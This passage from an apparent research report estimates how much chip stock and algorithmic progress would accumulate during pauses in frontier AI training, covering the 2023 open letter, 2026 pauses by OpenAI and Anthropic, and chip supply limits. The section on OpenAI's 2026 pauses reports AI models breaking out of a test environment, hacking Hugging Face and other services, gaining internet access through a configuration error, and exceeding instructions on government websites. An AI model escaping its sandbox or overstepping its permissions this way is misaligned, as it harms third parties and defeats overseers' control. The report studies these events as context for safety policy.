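| 10 | 1.00 | 17.2 | 0.39 | 8.4 | 2.84 |

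The fifth column is the capability gain divided by 0.55 units a year. Every row assumes the resumed run uses the same share of the chip stock as it did before the pause.

A much larger sample also shows modest gains on a single test. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It found that ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, by 0.79. At that rate, 1.9 times the compute would lift a score of 50% to about 55%. The comparison adjusts for the developer and the release period, but not for every difference in training method.

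Mertens and colleagues also attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, well above the half implied by the work of Ho and colleagues. Their estimate is higher partly because training compute rose almost 5,000-fold between the first and last top-scoring models they studied, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Their data also end before most reasoning models came out. Those models work through a problem at length before answering, and they owed much of their improvement to new methods.

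The estimates that hold methods fixed come from open models released in 2023 and 2024, so applying them to frontier models in 2026 is an extrapolation. Some evidence suggests that the gains shrink with scale. Whitfill and colleagues saw their trend flatten somewhat for the largest models, though less so after they accounted for how efficiently developers had split compute between model size and training data. Llama 3.1, the newest family that Ho and colleagues studied, had the lowest coefficient, 0.12, and they could not explain why. Newer models also rely more on reinforcement learning, and neither estimate isolates the returns to compute spent on it.

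### Better methods found during the pause

Researchers can improve algorithmic efficiency while the training of frontier models is paused. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the compute, each chip will be as useful as three were before when training resumes. This gain multiplies the effect of the larger chip stock, so a stock ratio of 1.9 and a threefold gain in efficiency have the same effect as 5.7 times the chips with the old methods.

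Recent estimates of the annual gain from better methods vary widely. Ho and colleagues put it at about sixfold, with a range from no gain to fiftyfold. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37. Mertens and colleagues found that shared improvements in methods multiplied efficiency by 7.5 between two periods centred about 1.6 years apart, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. By all three central estimates, a year of better methods contributes more than a year of constant chip output, which multiplies the stock by 1.9.

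How much of this progress would continue depends on what the pause forbids. Experiments took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so a rule that stopped only large final training runs would leave most of that work legal. A stricter rule might have less effect than intended. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements in pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) that Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek used in their models, and calculates how much hardware and computation the original researchers needed for each. About half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, and about half under a cap equal to the total compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

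The count leaves out failed experiments, many of the later tests that show whether a method works at scale, methods that companies keep secret, and methods used after pretraining. It therefore understates how much compute the research took. But researchers under a cap would find ways to use less compute, so the caps might block fewer discoveries than the count implies. The compute used to develop new methods has also been rising about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical improvement in 2028 will take around 1,000 H100s to develop, and a cap near that level could slow progress more.

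Counting improvements also treats them all as equally valuable. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much individual methods helped by removing them from a small model and retraining it. Most made little difference, and all of them combined reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. By extrapolation, they estimate that two changes account for 88% of the gains they could explain up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. One was replacing the LSTM, an older type of neural network, with the transformer, which current language models are based on. The other was a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data.

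The value of both changes depended on scale. In the experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a low level of performance and 29 times at a higher one. Some of the apparent progress in methods therefore comes from growing compute, and would stop while the largest run stayed the same size.

Barnett's list includes the transformer, which its inventors developed on a single machine with eight chips much slower than H100s. Researchers could therefore have developed the most valuable method of the period even under a severe cap, but its full value appeared only when developers used it in much larger runs. During a pause, researchers could accumulate similar methods through small experiments, and the gains would arrive when large runs resumed. Without large-scale tests, though, they would have trouble telling which methods deserved the investment.

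In Whitfill and colleagues' forecasting model, experiments are the bottleneck, and methods improve roughly in proportion to the compute available for experiments. Limiting chip production would then slow both improvements in methods and growth in the chip stock. The model assumes that additional researchers, human or AI, could not make up for a lack of chips. If existing AI systems can do much of the research during a pause, the model understates how far methods would advance.

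### A resumed run and the trend without a pause

A model trained after a pause can look like a large jump from the last model before it, even if it is less capable than a new model would have been by then without the pause. Both comparisons can be made on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues. Without a pause, fivefold annual growth in compute adds 0.27 units a year and better methods add 0.30. The total of 0.57 is close to the observed 0.55.

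The table compares runs that start on the same day, twelve months after the last run before the pause. That earlier run used 250,000 H100e. Since then, chip output has been constant, and OpenAI's fleet has grown as fast as the world's stock, from 1.74 to 3.3 million H100e.

| Run | H100e used | Compute relative to the last run | Gain without new methods (units) | Gain with a year of new methods (units) |
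|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1.25 million | 5 | – | 0.57 |
| Resumed, same share of the stock | 475,000 | 1.9 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Resumed, enough chips to match the trend | 1.25 million | 5 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Resumed, OpenAI's entire fleet | 3.3 million | 13 | 0.43 | 0.73 |

A developer that kept its earlier share of the chip stock would be about 3.5 months behind the trend if methods had advanced normally during the pause, and about 10 months behind if they had not advanced at all. To catch up fully, it would need normal progress in methods and a single training run using 1.25 million H100e. That is about three-quarters of the compute OpenAI would have for research if it still divided its fleet evenly. A determined developer could therefore return to the trend with its first run, but it would have to give up most of its experiments.

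Exceeding the trend would be harder. OpenAI could get about 3.6 months ahead by using its whole fleet, but it would have to stop serving customers for 150 days. It could do the same without a pause, with at least as many chips, so the stockpile alone does not put a resumed run above the trend. A pause could do that only by changing how developers spend, for example if they saved money for one very large run or expected their rivals to.

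The larger stock would also speed up research after the first run. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. On that assumption, a stock 1.9 times as large as when the pause began would make progress about 1.4 times as fast as it was then. This faster pace would narrow any remaining gap with a no-pause scenario only if progress in that scenario were slower, for instance because further improvements had become harder to find.

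### Pauses in other technologies

Whether developers would make such an effort is partly a historical question. In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a study for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger searched for technologies that had stopped improving for an outside reason while an important input kept improving. He used 21 case studies of technological progress and a database of 135 entries, most of which track cost and production over time. He looked through several hundred graphs for a steady trend, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the trend.

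The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War shifted industry to other work. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, but progress on the record did not resume in earnest until a jet-powered car broke it in 1963. The record then rose extremely fast for two years, but did not quite reach the earlier trend before another pause. Few people spent much money on the record, so the delay in using jet engines may have been due more to low interest than to the engines being unavailable.

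The capacity of optical cables fits the pattern even better, since it paused and then fully returned to the trend. But the pause had a technical cause, because the next generation of cables needed three changes at once. Particle accelerators advanced in similar steps as physicists exhausted one design and invented another. Prohibition in the United States would have been a useful test, since the government banned alcohol and later lifted the ban, but Heninger could not find comparable production costs from before and after.

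A reader of the study suggested looking at navies between the world wars. An agreement at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 nearly ended the construction of new battleships, and after the limits expired in 1936 the United States built a far larger fleet, including many aircraft carriers. Heninger examined figures for the total tonnage of national navies, which seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. On a naval historian's advice, he then concluded that the figures were too unreliable to use, because they mixed warships with support vessels and were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten. Better figures might still not settle the question, since the United States built most of those ships because it was at war and would have built a great many even without an earlier treaty.

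Heninger concludes that AI progress is more likely to resume at a similar or slower pace after a pause than to jump ahead. His search is weak evidence about the size of a jump, because very few of the technologies had gone through an imposed pause that later ended. His explanations for why there are so few examples are more useful. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules, as happened with research on recombinant DNA in the 1970s. Investors and skilled workers may leave a field during a ban, and workers are slow to return. The input may also stop improving if the banned technology was its main use.

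That last explanation applies less to a pause that leaves existing models in use. AI is almost the only market for AI chips, so a ban on all AI would remove most of the demand for them. A ban on training alone would leave the customers who run existing models, so chipmakers would have a reason to keep producing as long as those customers kept buying.

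## Short pauses: the six months proposed in 2023 and OpenAI's two weeks in 2026

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They did not ask chipmakers to stop. The pause did not happen, but chip sales over the following months show roughly how much computing power would have piled up if customers had bought as many chips during a pause as they did without one.

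### The chip stock in 2023

The quarterly sales estimates that Epoch AI published in January 2026 add up to 0.40 million H100e by the end of March 2023, 1.04 million by the end of September and 2.26 million by the end of March 2024. These totals give a stock ratio of 2.6 for a six-month pause and 5.7 for a one-year pause. Both ratios are too high because the data leave out chips sold before 2022.

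Epoch AI's older series on Nvidia's installed chips goes back further and allows a rough correction. Epoch AI measures that series in 16-bit operations and assumes that a chip starts work three months after its sale. Dividing the series by the H100's 16-bit speed, which is half its 8-bit speed, gives about 0.43 million H100e sold by the end of 2021. The middle row of the table adds this amount to each of the three totals.

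| Way of counting | End of March 2023 (million H100e) | End of September 2023 (million H100e) | End of March 2024 (million H100e) | Stock ratio, six months | Stock ratio, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and Google sales since 2022 | 0.40 | 1.04 | 2.26 | 2.6 | 5.7 |
| The same, plus Nvidia's earlier chips | 0.83 | 1.46 | 2.69 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Older series, Nvidia only | 1.08 | 1.44 | 2.40 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

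The older series gives lower ratios mainly because it includes more than twice as much computing power from A100-generation chips sold in 2022, 0.54 million H100e against 0.23 million in the sales data. Different price assumptions probably explain part of the gap. The older series assumes that chip prices fall by 30% a year, so a given revenue implies more chips, while the newer method described by Epoch AI keeps the A100 at $10,000 to $15,000 throughout 2022 and 2023. Press reports from 2023 put the A100 at about $10,000, which supports the newer method and therefore the middle row. If the older series also overcounts chips from before 2022 by a factor of two, the six-month ratio rises from 1.8 to 2.0.

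In a separate, simpler calculation, Epoch AI divided Nvidia's revenue by average prices and estimated that Nvidia sold roughly 3 million H100e from the start of 2022 to mid-2024. The quarterly estimates add up to 2.6 million for Nvidia over the same period.

The early data also leave out Google's older TPUs and all AMD, Amazon and Huawei chips sold before 2024. Epoch AI says those three companies made less than 10% of the total in the first quarter of 2024, but their share in its own data for that quarter is 25%, or about 18% without Amazon's Trainium2, whose count Epoch AI later cut. Leaving these companies out does not change the stock ratio if their sales grew at the same rate as Nvidia's, but the true ratio was higher if they started from almost nothing and grew faster.

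### The overhang objection in 2023

OpenAI had used the idea of a compute overhang a month before the letter appeared, in the February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that many people at the company thought it would be safest for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive early and for much more powerful systems to follow slowly. They thought so partly because an early arrival would leave a smaller compute overhang for rapidly scaling up the first AGI. Critics of the letter used similar reasoning to argue against a pause, since Nvidia would keep selling chips while it lasted.

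The same essay said that the leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the compute used to create new models. The letter quoted that passage and replied that the time had come. In early 2023, therefore, OpenAI favoured reaching AGI early but did not claim that every limit on training would backfire, and it left open when a limit should begin.

For a six-month pause, the reconstructed figures give little support to the critics' version. Training compute at the frontier was growing up to fivefold a year, or 2.2-fold in six months. A laboratory that resumed with its old share of a chip stock 1.8 times as large would have trained a smaller model than the trend implied. At the conversion rate used earlier, the extra chips were worth about two months of progress. After a one-year pause, the stock would have been 3.3 times as large, still less than the fivefold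 growth expected in a training run. The stock outgrows the trend only in the top row of the table, which excludes all chips sold before 2022.

Nvidia's move in 2023 from the A100 to the H100, which is about three times as fast, could have made the jump larger. Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, supplied 78% of the computing power sold between April and September. A laboratory limited by the number of chips it could connect in one cluster could have tripled its computing power by swapping A100s for H100s, even though the world's stock of computing power had less than doubled. It could have made the same swap without a pause, and by the autumn competitors would have been doing so too.

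OpenAI's version of the argument concerned delays of years, over which the stock of chips grows much more. The baseline stock of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 was about 24 times the stock of March 2023. If AGI had been possible in early 2023 but had arrived at the end of 2025, its developers would have had about 24 times as many chips to scale it up on. This supports the direction of OpenAI's argument, but it assumes that chip production grows at the same rate however fast AI advances. That assumption failed in 2023, when chip sales surged after ChatGPT's release. Because faster AI progress also sped up chip production, hurrying towards AGI was a doubtful way to reach it before the stock of chips grew large.

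Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. A six-month pause might therefore have delayed the company's next large run by much less than six months. Most of the chips delivered during the pause would have gone to the same buyers and been used for the same work as without a pause.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations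 continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it classed its Astra model as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

In late 2025, chipmakers shipped about 0.7 million H100e every two weeks. By the third quarter of 2026, they were shipping 1.2 to 1.4 million every two weeks, and the total stock had probably reached about 34 million by early August. Two weeks of shipments therefore gave a stock ratio of 1.04, equivalent to about four days of progress.

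OpenAI has not published the size of its fleet, but Epoch AI estimates that it had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. The industry's output grows 2.5-fold a year, and OpenAI's own fleet grew fourfold in 2025. If the fleet has since grown at a rate between those two, it had 3 to 4 million H100e when the August pause began. The table applies those growth rates to each pause. OpenAI did not say when the hold on its largest run began, so the second row assumes that the hold lasted six weeks, starting soon after the July incident.

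| Pause | Length | World shipments (million H100e) | Stock ratio | Growth of OpenAI's fleet (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models for deployment, August | 14 days | 1.2–1.4 | 1.04 | 0.1–0.2 |
| Largest planned run, to 28 August | 42 days (assumed) | 3.7–4.1 | 1.1 | 0.3–0.6 |
| Frontier training and internal inference, September | 11 days | 1.0–1.1 | 1.03 | 0.1–0.2 |

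*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's largest training run up to its release. The run probably took about 250,000 H100e, and OpenAI may have added between two-fifths and four-fifths of that amount during the two-week pause. OpenAI already had far more than 250,000 H100e, so this increased its whole fleet by 4% to 5%. The company was adding chips at the same rate before the pause.

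New safeguards may have used up much of that gain. OpenAI now runs automated monitors during all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for its more capable models, and it estimates that they add roughly 20% to the inference compute they monitor. If the monitored work uses a fifth to a quarter of the fleet, the monitors need about as much computing power as the fleet gained in two weeks. They also continue to need it after the pause, though the gain in chips happened only once.

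The September pause was shorter but covered more. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, had teams of agents look for ways out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

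Early coverage gave a different reason for that pause. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a Norwegian report, linked it to agents that had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. OpenAI had disclosed that episode only hours before announcing the pause. According to both accounts, OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in new safeguards. The company also expected to need further pauses as the technology developed. Several short pauses are not equivalent to one long pause, because a developer can train between them using the chips that have arrived.

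### A pause by one company and a pause by all

When one company pauses, its rivals keep training, so the largest run in the industry can keep growing and the overhang need not widen. The paused company resumes with more chips, but its rivals have bought more too, so it has lost time without gaining hardware relative to them.

OpenAI could make up part of the lost time with the chips it adds during the pause. If it postponed a 150-day run by two weeks and kept the same share of its fleet on the run, the run would have 4% to 5% more chips and take 142 to 145 days. The model would then be finished six to nine days late instead of fourteen. A rival that did not pause could use its own new chips to train a larger model, and would still be ahead.

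On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). At the output projected for late 2026, chipmakers will ship about 5 million H100e in six weeks, enlarging the stock by about a tenth. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the shorter wait to competition and to investors who want new models quickly.

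UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller research projects continue during the delay and that Amodei expects them to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time. He also argues that only a law can make every company comply. The 2023 letter called for a government moratorium with the same aim.

A pause by all developers widens the overhang by the full growth in the stock of computing power, and every laboratory can start training on its new chips on the same day. No laboratory has fallen behind the others, which removes one reason to rush. But each may still commit an unusually large share of its chips to the first run for fear that a rival will do the same.

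Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers limit capability instead of stopping training (Exame, *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura*, 2026). They would agree not to pass a common ceiling until they could monitor their models better. If developers could measure capability reliably, neither a larger stock of computing power nor a better method could produce a more capable model while the ceiling held.

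One measure Pachocki suggests is how well a model predicts the next token in a fixed set of text. On a sample of OpenAI's internal code, the prediction error was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and he thinks new capabilities may appear at 0.68 to 0.70. But laboratories train on different data, and training after pretraining can make a model more capable without changing its score. Developers that kept adding chips could then use them for reinforcement learning and exceed the intended limit while their scores stayed within it. The plan also sets no end date. The ceiling would stay until monitoring improved, and chips would accumulate until then.

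## A pause of one to three years with chip production unrestricted

The world's chip stock grew by about 4% during OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026. A worldwide pause of one year would roughly double the stock, and a pause of three years could multiply it by 4 to 27. The table starts from the baseline of 20 million H100e in stock and 18 million a year in output. It assumes that every developer stops training new frontier models on the same day, that existing models stay in use, and that no law limits chip production. Stock ratios are in brackets.

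| Annual growth in output | Stock after one year (million H100e) | Stock after two years (million H100e) | Stock after three years (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 (1.9) | 56 (2.8) | 74 (3.7) |
| 1.35-fold | 41 (2.0) | 69 (3.5) | 108 (5.4) |
| 1.7-fold | 44 (2.2) | 84 (4.2) | 153 (7.6) |
| 2.5-fold | 49 (2.5) | 123 (6.2) | 307 (15) |
| 3.3-fold | 55 (2.7) | 169 (8.5) | 547 (27) |

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock has doubled about every seven months since 2022, and the bottom row uses that growth rate. The 2.5-fold row uses the growth rate of quarterly sales since 2024.

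The two slower growth rates come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress. Dean expects chip designs to deliver 1.35 times as much computing power per area of silicon each year, so output would grow at that rate even if factories processed the same amount of silicon every year. He also expects production limits to slow growth in the amount of silicon processed to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. Together, the two rates make output grow about 1.7-fold a year. The top row is therefore a quite pessimistic assumption about production, since it would hold only if factories processed less silicon each year or designs stopped improving.

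Retiring old chips would change the ratio little. If owners scrapped every chip sold before 2025 by the end of a three-year pause, the ratio would fall from 3.7 to 3.4 with constant output and from 15.4 to 15.0 with 2.5-fold growth.

The next table converts the stock ratios into months of frontier progress at the rate used earlier, again assuming that the resumed run uses the same share of the stock as the last run before the pause.

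| Annual growth in output | Jump after one year (months) | Jump after two years (months) | Jump after three years (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| 1.35-fold | 2.6 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| 1.7-fold | 2.9 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| 2.5-fold | 3.3 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| 3.3-fold | 3.7 | 7.8 | 12.1 |

When chip output grows at a steady rate near 2.5-fold, the stock of compute grows exponentially with the length of the pause, but the jump in capability grows only linearly, because capability follows the logarithm of compute. Each year of pause adds about 3.3 months to the jump. Estimates of longer jumps are less certain because they extrapolate a relationship measured on small open models to a much wider range of compute.

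In every row, the first training run after the pause would fall short of the earlier trend. Fivefold annual growth would have multiplied training compute by 125 in three years, compared with 27 in the bottom row. To match that trend, a developer would need about 31 million H100e for one run. That would be 42% of the stock if chip output had stayed constant, or 10% if it had grown 2.5-fold a year. The last run before the pause used about 1.25% of the stock at the time.

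The overhang would still be very large. At the end of 2025, a training run using the whole stock of chips could already have been 80 times the size of the largest actual run. After a three-year pause, that factor would be about 300 if chip production stayed constant and 1,200 with 2.5-fold growth in production.

### Whether output could keep growing

A modern AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply the data. Factories cut the dies from slices of silicon called wafers. Advanced packaging then joins the dies and the memory on a base with dense wiring. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced logic dies, also owns the leading packaging process, CoWoS.

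Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. It calculated how much of each component their chips required, including chips in inventory, and compared that with the world's supply. It derived the wafer supply from TSMC's revenue and estimated prices, and took the HBM supply from the memory maker Micron's market estimates and the packaging supply from analysts' figures. These inputs are uncertain, but a moderate error in them could not explain the difference between 12% and 90%.

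TSMC could process 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. At the midpoints, capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025. Multiplying by Dean's factor of 1.35 for better designs gives 3.5-fold and 2.5-fold growth, close to the two fastest rates in the table. The match is partly luck, given the wide ranges, but it suggests that 3.3-fold growth reflects a period when packaging capacity was expanding unusually fast.

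Three more years at either rate would use up the slack in logic production. If designs improve 1.35-fold a year, 2.5-fold annual growth would require 6.4 times as much silicon in 2028 as in 2025. AI designers used 12% of the advanced wafers made in 2025, so in 2028 they would need the equivalent of about 76% of that year's output. At 3.3-fold annual growth they would need about 175%, and TSMC would have to build a great deal of new capacity even if it stopped making phone and laptop chips.

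The other 88% of advanced production was also in use. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* (2026) reports that TSMC's most advanced factories were running at full capacity in the spring of 2026. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called supply "very tight" and said a new factory takes two to three years to build. The company planned to spend about $55 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2026, 34% more than in 2025. AI chip designers can outbid other customers for existing capacity, but they can't get much new capacity quickly.

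Memory production may be harder to expand. The three large HBM producers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, had sold most of their 2026 supply by the spring, and demand was likely to exceed supply for at least three more years. Memory rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. A training pause could add to the shortage, because generating answers depends more on memory than training does. If designers responded by putting more memory on each chip, as Nvidia did with the GB300, a limited supply of HBM would be enough for fewer H100e.

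Another reason to expect slower growth is lead time, the wait between planning an AI project and deploying its product. Epoch AI estimates a lead time of about half a year when a developer needs to buy chips, about two years when chipmakers must upgrade a factory, and four to five years when they must plan and build a new one. It argues that investors prefer to raise spending in steps, seeing the returns on each step before the next. Every tenfold increase in a developer's compute would then lengthen the lead time by about a year.

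At its recent growth rate, OpenAI's computing hardware would be worth $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI projects that longer lead times would delay this to about 2035, which implies average growth of about 1.5-fold a year in dollars, down from 2.2-fold. But OpenAI's spending has since sped up, and its commitments for 2026 are about three times its 2025 spending. Epoch AI also acknowledges that determined builders can shorten lead times, as xAI did when it completed its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

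Chip output would stay high early in a pause because of lead times. TSMC makes a logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and equipment ordered up to two years earlier would still be arriving. Chipmakers could leave new equipment unused if orders collapsed, but they would have the capacity to keep increasing output for the first year or more.

In April 2025, Dean forecast that packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would limit growth in chip production to a factor of 1.65 a year, or about 2.25 when better chip designs were included. Later estimates can be used to check this forecast.

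| | Dean's forecast (million H100e) | Later estimate (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2024 | 8.5 | 6.6 |
| Output in 2025 | 11 | 13 |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 | 20 |
| Output in 2026 | 25 | 27–29 |
| Stock at the end of 2026 | 40 | 47–49 |

The 2026 estimates assume that fourth-quarter shipments only equal those in the third quarter. Even so, output exceeds Dean's forecast in both years, and the stock tripled in 2025, whereas his table has it doubling. One reason is that chips improved faster than he expected. He projected that Nvidia's Rubin would be about six times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit operations, but it is 8.8 times as fast by Nvidia's 8-bit rating. His forecast, which was based on supply bottlenecks, was thus somewhat too low over its first two years, which is a reason for caution about later forecasts of a slowdown.

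Customers would also have to pay for the growth. In the third year of the pause, chipmakers would deliver about 184 million H100e at 2.5-fold growth, or 378 million at 3.3-fold. At $5,000 per H100e, which is below the price assumed earlier for Rubin, those deliveries would cost $0.9 trillion or $1.9 trillion. By comparison, the five largest data-centre investors plan to spend a little over $750 billion in total in 2026, including on buildings, according to Hindustan Times.

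Growth of 3.3-fold a year for three years therefore looks very unlikely. Growth of 2.5-fold a year is plausible for a one-year pause, and 2026 shipments have grown at roughly that rate. Sustaining it for three years would require chipmakers to shift most advanced silicon production to AI or improve designs much faster than 1.35-fold a year. If growth slowed to 1.7-fold a year after 2027, as Dean's figures suggest, the stock ratio for a three-year pause starting at the end of 2026 would be about 10.5 instead of 15.

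### Whether customers would keep buying

All the growing cases assume that customers want the chips. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this. It argues against the claim that a pause does more harm than good because capabilities would rebound quickly afterwards. According to that claim, researchers learn most about safety from models close to superhuman ability, and a fast rebound would give them less time with such models than steady progress would.

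The post accepts the premise about safety research for the sake of argument but gives reasons to doubt that the rebound would be fast. Progress depends on hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, including skilled teams, and a pause would reduce demand for all of them. Companies would invest less in chip design and factories, and fewer people would enter the field. Many improvements must also come one after another, so developers might need nearly as long to work through the overhang as they would have without a pause. The post estimates that the rebound would have to happen within months, or perhaps a year, for safety researchers to lose much time.

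The author wrote the post in August 2023, when AI chips were scarce, and took the shortage as evidence that chipmakers expanded cautiously even during a boom. They would probably be more cautious, the author argued, after their largest customers cut back. One commenter answered that factories can only expand so fast and that Nvidia, as a near-monopolist, had reason to limit supply. The shortage is consistent with both the author's explanation and the commenter's, so it can't show how chipmakers would behave in a pause.

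Other replies said that customers would still want to run existing models, and that commitments companies had already made would keep investment in hardware research going for several years. Another commenter thought a pause restricted to training the largest models would leave "90% of the problem", since hardware and methods would advance almost as fast as before. The post's author asked whether the laboratories would really keep raising their spending through a ten-year pause.

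One commenter warned that over three years, chips would deliver 64 times as much compute per dollar, better methods would contribute another factor of 64, and higher spending a factor of 8, for a total of about 32,000. Hardware has improved far more slowly than that. At the prices in section 2, a dollar spent on Rubin in late 2026 buys 2.5 to 3.8 times as many H100e as a dollar spent on the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. Replacing the 64 for hardware with a factor of 4 reduces the total to about 2,000, most of which comes from better methods and higher spending.

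A training pause would directly reduce demand for chips only modestly at first. The five leading developers used about 31% of the world's chips at the end of 2025. If they used half of those for research, as OpenAI did, a pause that ended all their research would free about 3 million H100e, equal to two months of baseline output. Most proposals would free less because they allow at least some experiments.

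Companies would quickly find other work for those chips. In March 2026 Anthropic began limiting access to its tools at busy times, and OpenAI closed its video generator Sora to free computing power, according to Hindustan Times. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI video generation, cites a 330-fold rise in the number of tokens Google processed each month, from 9.7 trillion in May 2024 to more than 3.2 quadrillion two years later.

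But usage would have to keep growing to support constant chip sales, let alone rising ones. Coignion and colleagues modelled AI video with the number, length and resolution of videos frozen at 2026 levels, and found that better chips and software would cut the number of GPUs needed by about half by 2030. The fleet's total computing power would fall less, if at all, because each new GPU is faster, but operators would still need to buy few GPUs beyond replacements. The surge in tokens also came while developers were releasing better models every few months, and a pause would stop those releases.

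In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development of frontier models. The Business Times' *AI slowdown calls from Anthropic, OpenAI may weigh on chip stocks* (2026) quotes fund managers and strategists who expected chip shares to fall briefly and then recover. Billy Leung of Global X Management said the agreement did not change spending on chips and power, and that companies would have longer to earn money from what they had built. Charu Chanana of Saxo Markets expected demand for computing power to continue, but noted that investors had also priced technology shares on the assumption of a relentless pace of model development.

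These forecasts were about a slower pace of training, not a halt, and came from people at firms that sell investments. Nvidia's strong results that autumn supported the forecasts. Customers evidently canceled few orders in response to short pauses and calls for restraint, but they also had good reason to expect training to continue.

During a long pause, developers would have a reason to delay buying chips for training, because the same money would buy more computing power later if chips kept improving. A company that expected to resume training in three years would buy only what it needed for inference at first and place its training orders shortly before the pause ended. If every developer did this, chipmakers could not fill all the orders at once, so some developers would buy early for fear of a shortage.

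The middle scenario below assumes that output grows 2.5-fold in the first year because of existing orders, then halves each year as demand weakens. In the harsher scenario, output starts halving as soon as the pause begins. The rate of decline is an assumption, chosen to show how much a severe loss of demand would change the result.

| Demand during the pause | Stock ratio, one year | Stock ratio, two years | Stock ratio, three years | Jump after three years (months) |
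|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | 2.5 | 6.2 | 15 | 10.0 |
| Output grows for a year, then halves each year | 2.5 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Output stays constant | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Output halves each year from the start | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

In the middle scenario, annual output falls to about 11 million H100e by the end of the third year, well below the baseline. The stock still grows almost fivefold because factories delivered so many chips in the first two years. The LessWrong argument therefore matters more for a three-year pause than for a one-year one. If it is right about demand, the jump after three years shrinks from ten months to about six.

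### Risk after a pause in formal models

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses a model to estimate the risk after a pause. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that surpasses top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The paper's worked example assumes that, without a pause, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Both figures are judgements of the AI Futures Project.

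The chance of catastrophe in any month is a hazard rate with this form:

**hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × protection from safety research**

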